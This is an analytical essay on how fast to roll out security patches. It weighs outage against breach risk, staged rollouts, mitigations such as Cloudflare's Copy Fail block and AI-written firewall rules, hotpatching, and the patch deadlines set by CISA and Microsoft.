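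Suppose that one bad fix in 20 causes a fault that appears only after 48 hours, as the Azure networking fault did on some machines, and the rest cause faults within half an hour. For the flaw under attack, the best rollout still takes about 14 hours. The slow fault then reaches every machine, which adds $10,000 to the expected loss, but a rollout of two days or more would add more than that in breach losses. When nobody is attacking, it makes sense to wait for slow faults, so the best rollout for the typical flaw grows from seven days to about 16.

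The formula also assumes that patching half the machines removes half the breach risk. Ioannidis and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that even one unpatched machine can be a large risk if it sits in the wrong place. If attackers need only one way in, the risk stays near its full level until the last machine is patched, and the best rollout time falls from 14 hours to 10. An operator can reduce this problem by patching the machines that outsiders can reach right after the canaries.

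The cost of an outage may also not rise in proportion to the number of machines that are down, as in the earlier hospital example. If the cost grows with the square of the share that is down, and a full outage still costs $10 million, the best rollout takes only about six hours, because small outages cost much less.

The breach loss per hour also rises during a rollout, because a published fix helps attackers. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of when to release powerful AI models, an attacker who has already found a flaw can switch to reverse-engineering a patch as soon as one ships. An operator who patches slowly from the first hour may be safe initially but in serious danger by evening. If so, it makes sense to run the canary stage as early as possible.

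Attackers can also adapt to defenders' habits. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models a game with eight invented flaws, in which defenders reserve part of their patching effort for flaws on a public list of exploited ones. A flaw is listed once there is evidence of its exploitation, so the attackers' plans determine when that happens. A rule that looks best when researchers replay old attacks may do worse once attackers respond to it. If every firm took a week to patch unlisted flaws, attackers would have a good reason to strike widely on the second day, before the flaws were listed.

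Staff also have more than one patch to deal with. Cosandal and colleagues found that when a fixed budget has to cover both finding and patching flaws, expected exploitation is lowest when the two are in balance. A team that watches every rollout for 14 hours may have nobody left to look for the next flaw. Changing pace also takes resources. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) accounts for this by penalizing larger changes of policy more heavily. A firm that switches between one-week and 14-hour rollouts several times a month would need staff and tools ready for both.

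Finally, *T* leaves out the start delay, which may include days of waiting for approval. Murphy and Stone advise companies to set a target time for getting critical patches onto all affected machines, measure how long it takes, and separate the safeguards that matter from those that remain because of bureaucratic inertia.

### When other people pay for the outage

A firm choosing its own pace counts only its own losses, but its outages also hurt others. If a payment company goes down, for example, shops that rely on it can't take payments. Suppose an outage of the firm's whole fleet costs society $100 million in total, ten times what it costs the firm. The best rollout for society then takes about 45 hours instead of 14. The slower rollout would cost the firm about $10,000 more per patch on average and save everyone else about $43,000. The firm has little reason to slow down unless contracts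 or the law make it pay for its customers' losses.

Breaches hurt outsiders too. Most of the people whose records Equifax lost never chose to deal with the company, and a machine infected by a worm attacks its neighbours. If breach losses are ten times larger for society as well, the two effects cancel and the best rollout is again 14 hours. So society should want slower rollouts than a firm would choose where outage losses spread to outsiders more than breach losses do, as with a security program that runs on millions of other companies' computers, and faster ones from a company that mainly holds other people's data.

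### Letting others go first

The first firms to install a fix also show everyone else whether it works. Beattie and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their advice to wait would be much less effective if everyone followed it.

Firms are strongly tempted to let others patch first. In the seven-day rollout for a typical flaw, a firm that goes first loses about $1,200 on average. If it waits a day while another firm finds any fault, and then updates everything at once, it loses only about $180 in breaches. Ten such firms lose about $2,800 in total if one goes first and the others wait. If all ten wait a day, they learn nothing about the patch, so each still has to carry out its own careful rollout, and together they lose about $14,000. Each firm is better off going first than if nobody does, but much better off if another firm goes first.

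The incentive to let others patch first disappears when attackers are active. If each hour of delay costs $1,000, waiting a day costs $24,000, more than the $14,100 expected cost of going first with a careful rollout. Free-riding should therefore be common for ordinary patches and rare in emergencies.

*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) models a general version of this problem. Many people decide when to take a step they can't undo, such as adopting a new technology, and everybody learns gradually from those who have already taken it. Individuals consider the benefit of waiting for more information but ignore how much others would learn from their experience. They therefore move later and in smaller numbers than would be best for the group, and the gap is widest when learning could be fast.

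Patching fits the model only partly, because an operator can usually roll back a bad fix. But if the result carries over, better monitoring makes free-riding more harmful to the group, since everyone could quickly learn a lot from even a few early adopters.

The model is also encouraging because the people with the most to gain move first, whether they choose for themselves or a planner chooses for them. For patches, the first movers would tend to be the firms most exposed to attack, since waiting is riskiest for them.

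Readers of LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* (2002), a Linux news site's summary of work by Beattie and colleagues, argued over whether it is a problem if administrators wait for others to find a patch's bugs. One said that if most administrators wait 10 or 30 days, they will find bugs later, so the next study will recommend waiting even longer. Another suggested that everyone could install the patch on a test server within minutes. A third replied that the developer had already tested it that way, and that the remaining bugs appear only under the odd conditions of real use. This reader also doubted that waiting would cause trouble, because some users always install patches immediately, whatever the research recommends.

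That was a fair answer in 2002, when each administrator decided separately. It is weaker when software makes the choice, because a default waiting period applies to everyone who doesn't change it. In July 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub made Dependabot, its tool for updating the outside packages a project uses, wait before proposing ordinary new versions. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

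Waiting for others to upgrade first does less harm when the danger is malicious code. Willison (2025) notes that people usually spot poisoned releases of popular packages within hours, so those who upgrade automatically on the day of release are most at risk. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes one case in which altered packages that redirected cryptocurrency payments stayed up for about two hours. Security researchers and automated scanners can inspect a new package without depending on it, so everyone else can wait and still learn that it is dangerous. But if an accidental bug shows up only at peak traffic, somebody has to run the new version then to find it.

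One remedy is to pay the volunteers. In the example of ten firms, the nine that wait could cover the first firm's whole $1,200 loss and still be much better off. A 2006 study by August and Tunca, cited by Ioannidis and colleagues, found that vendors can offer rewards to get users to patch promptly when their unpatched machines endanger others. A vendor can also decide which customers receive the fix first instead of relying on volunteers. Choosing a new first group at random for each release would spread the risk fairly and give a better sample than the customers most eager to update.

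## Can exposure be cut before the fix reaches every machine?

An operator that rolls a patch out slowly can use mitigations to protect the machines still waiting for it. In the rollout formula, a mitigation lowers *H*, the expected breach loss per hour while the fleet is unpatched, which allows a slower rollout. Common mitigations differ a lot in which attacks they stop and what they break.

| Measure | What it stops | Time to apply | How to undo it | What it breaks |
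|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the service off the internet | Attacks from outside | Minutes | Reopen the connection | The service, for everyone outside |
| Switch off the vulnerable feature | Attacks that need the feature | Seconds if a switch exists | Switch it back on | Anything that uses the feature |
| Filter traffic at a firewall | Attacks that match a known pattern | Seconds to install, hours or days to write | Delete the rule | Legitimate requests that look like attacks |
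| Isolate a machine | An intruder spreading from that machine | Minutes, once staff decide | Reconnect it | The machine's work, and perhaps remote repair |

Operators can take a service off the internet without knowing anything about the flaw. In the earlier example, the exposed server loses an average of $1,250 an hour while attackers are using a flaw, so taking it offline until it is patched makes sense if the downtime costs less than that. For a typical flaw, which attackers will probably never use, the downtime would have to cost less than about $9 an hour.

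Isolating machines helps after a break-in, but deciding to do it usually takes longer than disconnecting them. In September 2026, AI agents carried out the later stages of an attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure. The institute detected the attack after 19 minutes but took 19 hours to start responding and nine more to contain it, according to *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026). Software could isolate suspicious machines automatically, but a false alarm on every machine would itself cause a correlated outage.

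### Switching off the vulnerable part

In May 2026 Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable versions of Linux, proposed a "killswitch" for the kernel. An administrator names a vulnerable function, and the kernel returns an error whenever a program calls it. The block takes effect immediately and disappears at the next restart, according to the proposal as quoted by Moore (2026), in *[PATCH] killswitch*. Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux kernel Developers Considering a Kill Switch* reports Levin's argument that most users would lose much less by going a day without one feature than by running a kernel with a known flaw.

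The killswitch could also make a system unstable, according to TechRadar's *Experts propose Linux kernel "killswitch" following worrying recent security issues*. Code that calls the disabled function may not be ready for it to fail, and Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began in much the same way. Because the killswitch resets when a machine restarts, a machine that restarts without the patch becomes vulnerable again.

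Cloudflare had to solve this problem for Copy Fail, one of the flaws in the 1Password study. Copy Fail lets anyone who can run a program on a Linux machine take full control of it. The researchers who found the flaw published it on April 29, 2026, and advised administrators to remove the affected kernel module. Cloudflare tried this in a test data centre that evening, found that other software depended on the module, and reversed the change before it reached customers, according to *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* (Arges, Zaman and Islam).

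Overnight, engineers wrote a narrower block that left the module in place but let only approved programs connect to it. Before switching it on, they recorded which programs used this interface across hundreds of thousands of servers and found that only one internal service used it. The block was protecting the fleet by the evening of April 30, a little over a day after disclosure.

The lasting fix required installing a new kernel and restarting every server, a process Cloudflare normally spreads over four weeks. Linux developers had fixed the flaw a month earlier, but a version of the fix for the kernel that most of Cloudflare's servers ran arrived only on the afternoon of April 30. Cloudflare tested it, resumed restarts at the normal pace on May 4, and relied on the block in the meantime. It also searched 48 hours of earlier logs for signs of the attack and found none.

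This is the company's own account, but it's detailed, and the order of the steps is worth copying. Recording who uses a feature before blocking it takes a few hours, breaks nothing, and shows what the block would break.

### Filters that AI writes

Operators can test a firewall rule on recorded traffic before it blocks anyone. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services does this. For each flaw, a model writes five candidate rules meant to recognise malicious web requests and ignore ordinary ones. The system tries them on ten invented requests and uses a second model prompt to look for faults. It also runs them on up to five billion records of real traffic and compares the matches with lists of known attackers. Security engineers review the rules that pass.

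In a trial on 50 flaws, the fault-finding step cut false positives by 67% and produced just as many good rules. Over the last four months of 2025, the system wrote rules more than four times as fast as the human team. Amazon still limited the number of flaws it fed in because the reviewers couldn't have kept up, so review is a bottleneck for AI-written filters as well as AI-written patches.

Some flaws don't show up in web traffic. When the researchers gave the system ten ordinary descriptions of flaws instead of its usual structured templates, it wrote eight rules, and people judged four usable. The most common reason for rejection was that no rule for web requests could have stopped the attack. *GenTI* (2026), a benchmark of AI rule writers, reports that current methods mostly produce variants of existing rules rather than new ones for unfamiliar attacks.

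Firewall rules written for one flaw can also block later ones. In May 2026, developers disclosed a batch of new flaws in React and Next.js, and Cloudflare's rules for two earlier React flaws covered some of them. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) still told customers to update immediately.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most complete measurements in *REFN*. They trained a small language model to write filters for published flaws. During training, the system tested each filter on recorded attacks and normal traffic. It rewarded the model for blocking the attacks and penalised it for blocking anything else. The filters ran on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer, placed between the network and the devices it protected. The tests covered 22 families of attack, including WannaCry and Log4j, and normal traffic from 65 types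 of device. For comparison, ten administrators patched the devices or wrote filters by hand.

| | REFN | Filters written by hand | Patching by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 7.1% | 89.3% | 81.9% |
| Normal traffic wrongly blocked | 0.3% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Mean time until protection was in place | 3.65 hours | 3 days 7 hours | 5 days 10 hours |

The comparison favors REFN because patching was bound to do badly on these devices, many of which could not be patched at all or needed somebody to plug in a cable. The model also trained on recorded traffic from the same 22 well-documented families. It would have less data to learn from for a newly published flaw, and missing background information or attack recordings caused 69% of REFN's failures. Encrypted traffic caused another 19%, since the gateway must either decrypt it or infer its contents from the parts it can read.

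If the 0.3% rate held on a network with a million legitimate exchanges a day, the filter would block about 3,000 of them. Yu and colleagues assume that attackers can't take over the gateway, although the BRICKSTORM intruders hid on network devices. They present REFN as a complement to patching, and the results support that modest claim.

### Patching without a restart

Many machines have a patch on disk for days before anybody restarts them. A hotpatch removes this wait by changing the running program's code in memory.

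Hotpatching can't handle every fix. Some fixes change the layout of a program's data, and a running program has already stored data in the old layout. *AutoPatch* (2024), a research system for small embedded devices that is unrelated to Microsoft's Windows Autopatch, could hotpatch 56 of 62 real flaws. Two of the six failures involved such changes. Windows also needs periodic "baseline" updates that require a restart, such as the one in April 2026.

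Microsoft says organisations typically allow three to five days after installing an update before forcing a restart. Four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each told Microsoft that hotpatching got 90% of their devices up to date in half the previous time, with no change to their policies. These figures come from *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026), which announced that Microsoft would turn hotpatching on by default from May 2026. Microsoft sells the service and chose the companies, so the figures are a best case, though removing the wait for a restart could plausibly have an effect of this size.

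Microsoft reports that 81% of enrolled devices in its own offices had the monthly update within 24 hours and 90% within five days. Coverage reached 95% in under three weeks, compared with up to nine months before hotpatching. The figures since hotpatching cover only enrolled devices, which run recent versions of Windows, so they probably leave out some of the oldest and slowest machines. Hotpatching also does little for the network equipment and old servers where exposure lasts longest, because they don't run recent versions of Windows.

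Nobody has published the share of hotpatches that go wrong. Tulip told a reader in March 2026 that millions of devices had used the technology for a year "without issue". But that month's hotpatch could stop Windows from resetting a PC, according to Microsoft's *March 10, 2026—Hotpatch KB5079420* (2026). Microsoft also had to fix a fault with Bluetooth devices, according to heise online's *Microsoft releases another unplanned hotpatch update for Windows 11*. A November hotpatch for Windows 11 could cause application errors, and the temporary workaround needed a restart, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Hotpatch KB5132043 Triggers 0xC0000099 App Errors* (2026).

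These are nuisances, but another November hotpatch could crash servers running Windows Server 2025. It crashed only machines that learned their network routes in a certain way, and only when one of those routes expired. KBY Technologies' *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash* reports that on November 25, about two weeks after the faulty update, Microsoft released a repair that needed no restart. Microsoft has not said how many servers crashed.

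Hotpatching can also be unavailable when it would help most. In June 2026, after somebody published a Windows flaw without giving Microsoft the usual notice, Microsoft shipped that month's security update in the ordinary form, and every hotpatch customer had to restart (itelio's *June 2026 Windows security update requires restart for hotpatch-enabled devices* reproduces the notice). In October 2025, an emergency fix removed a small number of servers from the hotpatch programme, and they needed restarts until January 2026, according to Petri's *Microsoft’s WSUS Fix Accidentally Breaks Hotpatching on Windows Server 2025*.

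None of this shows that hotpatches are worse than ordinary patches, which also break things. But people restarted their machines at different times, which unintentionally staggered ordinary patches, so a bad fix reached those who restarted late only after others had complained. Hotpatching removes that delay, so operators who adopt it have more need to roll out patches in deliberate stages. Microsoft's service keeps any stages and delays an administrator has already set.

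### Should mitigation come before patching?

Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, thinks organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". In a talk that Coker reports, he cited the Zero Day Clock, a website that estimates that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. Attackers tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw within 19 minutes of its disclosure in October 2026, and Amazon saw an attempt four days before the disclosure. O'Brien advises organisations to measure their mean time to mitigate rather than mean time to patch.

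The Zero Day Clock also extrapolates to an average time-to-exploit of one minute in 2027, but like other such figures, this covers only the first attack on anyone. PHP2Shell is better evidence for O'Brien's view, because no patching speed helps against an attack that comes four days before disclosure.

Others object that a mitigation leaves the flaw in place. Brandon, a poster on the kernel mailing list, angrily told Levin that developers have to fix vulnerabilities properly, however long it takes. The worry is reasonable, even though Levin offered the killswitch only as a stopgap. An organisation that judged itself by time to mitigate could score well while its machines stayed vulnerable for months.

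An emergency mitigation is also a rapid change to many machines, so it carries the same risk of a correlated outage as a rushed patch. Cloudflare's first attempt at blocking Copy Fail would have broken software in production if engineers had skipped the test data centre.

This objection is much weaker against most of O'Brien's recommendations, which include letting machines run only approved programs, giving each account and AI agent the fewest permissions it needs, and inspecting data before it leaves a device. An organisation can introduce these over months, with long soak times, before anybody finds the next flaw. During Copy Fail, Cloudflare's existing monitoring flagged the exploit within minutes when staff tried it, before they had written any rule for it.

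### When a slower patch is better

The rollout formula can show what a temporary mitigation is worth. In the earlier fleet example, attackers are using the flaw, *H* is $1,000 an hour and the best rollout takes about 14 hours. Suppose a filter blocks a fixed share of attacks from the start of the rollout.

| Share of attacks blocked | Best length of patch rollout | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
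| None | 14 hours | $14,100 | – |
| 50% | 20 hours | $10,000 | $4,100 |
| 90% | 45 hours | $4,500 | $9,700 |
| 99% | 6 days | $1,400 | $12,700 |

A mitigation is worthwhile only if it saves more than its total cost, including the cost of delaying the patch. If the patch has to wait two hours for a 90% filter, the exposure during the wait costs $2,000 and reduces the saving to $7,700. A ten-hour wait eliminates the saving. Operators can avoid some of this loss by starting the patch on canary machines while somebody writes the filter.

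The rest of the saving has to exceed the expected cost of an outage caused by the filter. If a bad filter did $10 million of damage, as a bad patch would, the filter would have to fail less than about once in 1,300 times, compared with once in 50 for the patch. But if staff could remove it within minutes and the outage cost only $500,000, a failure rate of up to 1.5% would be acceptable. So an irreversible mitigation is rarely worth rushing out, but a reversible one can be worthwhile even if it is somewhat unreliable.

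Switching off a feature also has a running cost. If that cost is *K* an hour across the fleet, the switch-off is worthwhile only when *K* is less than the hourly breach loss it prevents. In this example, *K* must be below $1,000 for a switch-off that blocks every attack. For the typical flaw, whose *H* is $7.40, switching off a feature that people use is hardly ever worthwhile. Removing features that nobody uses costs nothing, and Cloudflare now plans to find and delete unused parts of its kernel.

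The longer rollouts in the table are risky because attackers may find a way around the filter. Suppose they find one after one day and the operator doesn't react. With the 90% filter and a 45-hour rollout, the expected loss rises to about $8,800, which is still less than the expected loss from patching without a filter. With the 99% filter and a six-day rollout, it rises by about $48,000, because most machines are still unpatched when the filter stops working. An operator should take only part of the extra time that a good filter seems to allow, and be ready to speed up.

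Copy Fail was close to an ideal case for mitigating first. The patch needed a restart of every server, it wasn't ready for most of them on the first day, and the block affected only one legitimate program, which engineers could exempt. For a flaw in a web browser, patching first usually makes more sense. The vendor can ship the fix to everyone, a restart takes seconds, and a company that spent a day writing a filter would probably finish after its staff had updated.

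## Do today's patch deadlines and waiting periods fit the evidence?

A good mitigation can give an operator extra weeks to patch, but many organisations now have to install the patch by a date that someone else sets. The US agency CISA sets the strictest dates. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on June 10, is a binding operational directive, which US civilian agencies must obey. The directive's deadlines take effect on December 7, 2026.

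Before that, agencies had 14 days to fix almost any flaw on CISA's KEV list of exploited vulnerabilities, and six months if the flaw predated the list, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from the security company Tenable.

### CISA's four questions

CISA now asks four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine:

- Can strangers reach the machine from a public network such as the internet?
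- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, not just partial control?

The answers set the deadline. This table condenses the 16 combinations of answers in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

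| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Yes to any three questions, or all four | 3 days |
| On the KEV list, with at most one other yes | 14 days |
| Not listed, but on an exposed machine, and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Not listed, and either automatable on an unexposed machine or on an exposed machine with no other yes | 60 days |
| Not listed, not automatable and not on an exposed machine | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

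If a flaw due in three days is on the list and gives total control, the agency also has to check whether an intruder is already in its systems. Some accounts of the three-day rule are wrong. Tenable, for example, wrote that a listed flaw that gives total control is always due in three days, but it's due in 14 if it meets none of the other criteria.

When CISA tried the rule on one large agency's flaws, only 1% were due in three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The rest, under 39%, fell into the 14-day and 60-day groups, but CISA didn't say how many were in each.

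Delaying the patches for most flaws fits the evidence. In the rollout formula, the best rollout for a typical flaw takes about seven days. If outsiders can't reach the machines and the risk is a hundred times lower, it takes about ten weeks, so the fix may as well go in with the next upgrade. Waiting also reduces the number of changes, and so the chances of installing a bad one.

The 14-day deadline probably matters more than the three-day one. In Qualys' figures, about 86% of a year's exposure comes more than 14 days after CISA lists a flaw. If every organisation had met a 14-day deadline, that exposure would have disappeared, and a three-day deadline would have removed about another 10% of the year's total. If attackers lose interest over time, as Verizon found, the shares are roughly 70% and 23%. CISA's rules never applied to most of the organisations in those figures, but SecurityWeek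 reports that the agencies they did apply to faced no penalty for missing the old deadline.

### Where the sorting goes wrong

CISA first considers whether the machine is exposed. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that Cloudflare blocked, helps only an attacker who can already run a program on the machine, but a public web server with the flaw would still count as exposed. The patch would be due in three days if CISA listed the flaw and in 14 if it didn't. Cloudflare normally spreads its restarts over four weeks, so a federal agency that did the same would miss either deadline.

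An agency can get more time by taking a machine off the internet. Tenable calculated that this would move 76.7% of a machine's flaws to a later deadline. A narrow block like Cloudflare's doesn't seem to qualify for the extra time, because the machine stays reachable. In its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein interprets CISA's answers to common questions as making the patch the default remedy. An agency that has "severe difficulty" with a particular patch has to contact CISA.

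The same question can also understate a flaw's risk. An office computer counts as unexposed even though an attack on a flaw like Follina can reach it by email. If CISA decided that such an attack can't be fully automated because somebody has to open the document, the patch would be due in 14 days even while attackers were exploiting the flaw.

The 60-day group is too generous for flaws that a worm could use. The Windows flaw behind WannaCry would have met two criteria on an internal machine before anyone attacked it, because an attack could be automated and gave total control. Microsoft released the fix on March 14, 2017, and the worm struck 59 days later. An agency that used the full 60 days would have been infected a day before its deadline. CISA would have shortened the deadline to three days if it had seen attacks after the exploit leaked in April, so this part of the rule depends on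 CISA noticing attacks quickly.

The share of flaws that must be patched within three days will probably grow. As models get better at finding targets and writing exploits, attackers will be able to automate more attacks, and each flaw that becomes automatable will meet one more criterion for the three-day deadline.

### Can agencies do it in three days?

Chris Butera, who leads cybersecurity at CISA, said the agency chose three days instead of 24 hours because agencies should be able to meet the longer deadline (AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*). Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list and now works at runZero, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch that quickly. He and a colleague counted 31 listed flaws that already had three-day deadlines in June, and they expected many more (runZero).

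Actual patching times support Beardsley, since the median organisation takes 43 days to remove a listed flaw completely. But that figure covers whole fleets, and most of the three-day combinations involve exposed machines, which are a small part of a fleet.

The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* also questions whether understaffed agencies can answer the four questions. This seems a smaller problem, because CISA publishes three of the answers for every CVE, leaving the agency to work out only which of its machines are exposed. That can still be hard. Beardsley asks whether a machine becomes exposed when somebody finds a flaw in the firewall in front of it. CISA can't easily check the answers either, since many agencies had blocked the addresses it scans from, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026).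 The directive orders agencies to stop blocking those addresses.

If an agency can patch within three days, it has time to stage the rollout. The best rollout for the earlier fleet under attack took about 14 hours, and the US standards agency's emergency schedule would also fit.

But CISA sets a deadline only for finishing. An agency could spend 58 hours getting approval, run the same 14-hour rollout and still be on time. Its expected loss would be about $72,000 instead of $14,100, with nearly all of it coming from the wait. A target for when to patch the first canary would do more to prevent this than a shorter deadline for finishing.

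CISA's separate guidance for the most serious cases sets shorter deadlines. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a law firm's summary, staff should work out within two hours of a listing whether the flaw affects them. Within 24 hours, they should save the evidence that a restart would erase and then apply the patch. They have the next two days to analyse the evidence and write a report. The steps in the summary don't include testing the patch or trying it on a canary. An agency could run a short canary while staff collect evidence from the other machines, and CISA should recommend this.

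The check for intruders is the best part of the rule, because a patch can't undo a break-in that has already happened. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 that agencies had two days left to address flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. Attackers could use the flaws to take over a web server without a password. A deadline of two or three days can't help the first victims of a flaw like PHP2Shell, which attackers were trying to exploit before its disclosure, but the rule can make those victims look for an intruder.

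Wiley Rein's lawyers call CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". They also point out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them.

### Microsoft's three days

In 2026, Microsoft also settled on three days, but for nearly every Windows update. *Protect your estate* (AriaUpdated, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog for administrators, says organisations often gave themselves 14 or 28 days. Microsoft now rates a computer as current if it gets the latest security update within three days, exposed between three and seven days, and critical after that. The post acknowledges that the faster schedule can cause disruption.

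An administrator controls the pace of Windows updates with three settings. The deferral is how long Windows waits after a release before offering it to a computer. The deadline is how long the user then has before Windows forces the installation. The grace period gives the user some control over when to restart. Jeremy Chapman, a director at Microsoft, recommends a deferral under three days, a deadline of zero or one day and a grace period of at most two days (Petri's *Microsoft Urges Faster Windows Update Deployment As AI Accelerates Cyberattacks*). With a two-day deferral and the longest deadline and grace period he recommends, a computer could take five days to restart, and it would count as exposed in Microsoft's own report.

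Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026) interprets Microsoft's advice to mean that nobody should delay updates for more than three days. Microsoft's wording in *Deploy Windows 11 updates to counter AI-discovered threats* is softer and refers to devices "where you can afford to tighten deployment timelines".

Microsoft still wants companies to stage their updates. Its Autopatch service divides computers into groups called rings, from a Test ring to a Broad ring, and *Supercharging our enterprise with Windows 11 and AI PCs* describes sets of up to 50 rings at Microsoft itself. Within the new limits, an administrator could patch one ring on the day of release, another the next day and everyone else the day after that. That leaves time to catch a fault that shows up in a day's work, but not one that takes three days to appear.

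If something goes wrong, an administrator can pause the release. According to Microsoft's *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* (2026), pausing protects computers that haven't received the release but doesn't roll back the others. Autopatch can now also distribute repairs to Windows computers that no longer start, an ability customers lacked during the CrowdStrike outage.

### Is it still worth waiting a week or two?

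Small companies have good reasons to keep waiting before they patch every machine. Patch Day Alert's *Patching Windows when your test ring is two laptops* advises them to patch a pilot group at once and everybody else after seven to ten days. A pilot on two laptops won't reveal much, but the wait works even if the pilot finds nothing, because other people will find the bugs and complain about them online.

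A waiting period also protects against updates that break other software. Microsoft's June 2026 update made Office programs freeze or crash on some computers because it clashed with Check Point's security software. Check Point promised a fix within 24 hours of explaining the problem, so waiting a few days might have been enough to avoid it.

Home computers usually install updates automatically, so they serve as an early test for companies that wait. They are a poor test for a fault like the one in June, because most home users don't run corporate security software. A company therefore still needs a few of its own ordinary office machines in the first ring.

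In the earlier workstation example, when a flaw is under attack, an unpatched workstation loses an expected $10 a day to breaches. Waiting ten days instead of two therefore costs $80 and can save at most the $5 expected damage from a bad fix. For a typical flaw, the extra eight days cost about 60 cents, so waiting is reasonable if at least an eighth of bad fixes are discovered in that time.

A Windows update, though, combines many fixes, and a company can't install the urgent ones without the rest. By Windows Latest's figures, Microsoft's monthly releases fixed at least one zero-day, a flaw that was known or under attack before its fix came out, in five of the first six months of 2026. At the Qualys rate, attackers would eventually use about ten of the roughly 1,400 flaws fixed in October, though those flaws are spread over several products.

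This is the best argument for Microsoft's rule. It also weakens CISA's promise that agencies can defer fixing most flaws, since a fix that could wait until the next upgrade often arrives in the same package as one due within days.

Spies use some of those zero-days against only a few targets, so the $80 figure is too high for many companies. A wait of two or three days still looks about right for office computers in most months, with a longer wait for machines that are hard to repair.

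The bigger weakness of Microsoft's advice is that it speeds up patching on the machines that companies already patch fastest. A company that cuts its laptop patching time from ten days to three but patches its network equipment no faster has probably put its effort in the wrong place. CISA's rule is better in this respect because it covers every kind of machine.

### Why packages get the opposite advice

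Developers who use open-source packages increasingly hear that they should wait a few days before adopting a new version, and GitHub's Dependabot tool now does this by default. The delay is meant to protect them from hijacked releases, in which an attacker takes over a maintainer's account or a vendor's servers and publishes malicious code as an ordinary update. NotPetya and the altered packages that redirected cryptocurrency payments both reached victims this way.

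Waiting to install a version that fixes no vulnerability does little harm, because the delay doesn't help attackers. Suppose a project uses 500 packages that each publish a new version every month, and one version in 100,000 is malicious. The project installs 6,000 versions a year and has about a 6% chance of installing a malicious one if it takes each version at once. People usually notice malicious releases of popular packages within hours, so waiting a day or two avoids most of that risk.

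Waiting periods usually exempt security fixes, but a tool like Dependabot can apply the exemption only once an advisory identifies the release as a security fix. In the Node.js packages covered by *X.js*, the advisory typically still comes a day or more after the patch. Until then, the fix waits like any other new version, although attackers can already read it. Maintainers can close this gap by publishing the advisory and the fix together.

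A waiting period of a few days won't stop a patient attacker. In 2024, a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool used by many Linux systems, went unnoticed for almost five weeks after its first release. Most Linux systems escaped because their distributors take months to adopt new versions. Attackers who know that everyone waits three days can also write code that stays inactive for four, though automated scanners may still spot it.

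Patch deadlines and waiting periods mostly don't conflict, because deadlines guard against flaws in the version already installed and waiting periods guard against malicious releases. They do conflict when an urgent fix comes from a source that attackers might have hijacked. A sensible compromise then is to wait a few hours, check that the advisory and the release match, and install the fix first on a canary system that holds no passwords or customer data.

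### When everyone follows the same clock

Each rule also affects how many organisations change their software at the same time.

| Rule | Start | Finish | Sorted by exposure? | What happens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Up to the agency | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade | Yes | Late updates, just before the deadline |
| Microsoft | Under 3 days after release | About 5 days after release | No | Broad rollouts on the second day |
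| Waiting a week or two | After 7 to 14 days | Often a forced restart | No | Little, because companies choose different days |
| Package waiting period | After a few days | None | No | Automatic updates when the wait ends |

CISA's deadline applies only to civilian agencies, but others may adopt it. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, suggests that insurers may use it as a benchmark. Wiley Rein expects federal contracts to include it and warns that companies may mistake it for a schedule everyone should follow. CyberScoop quotes Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, as saying that Britain and India had issued similar guidance.

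A shared three-day deadline for flaws on the KEV list is less dangerous than it looks. Rapid7 found a median gap of five days between a flaw's publication and its listing, so if the patch came out when the flaw was published, other customers have usually run it for about a week by the deadline. The risk is higher when CISA lists a flaw on the day the patch comes out, because nobody has any experience with the fix.

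Staging helps in that case too. Suppose 100 agencies each run the earlier 14-hour rollout on a fleet under attack, and all start in the same hour. A bad fix then reaches about 3.5% of the machines at every agency before staff halt it. All 100 agencies have a problem on the same morning, but none goes down completely.

If the agencies start at different times over six hours, and a warning from the first one reaches the others within an hour, only about 17 of them install the bad fix. Starting later costs the average agency $3,000 in breach risk and saves it about $5,900 in outage risk. If the warning takes more than about three and a half hours, the added breach risk outweighs the savings. Assigning different start times would therefore be worthwhile only if CISA had a fast way for agencies to report bad patches.

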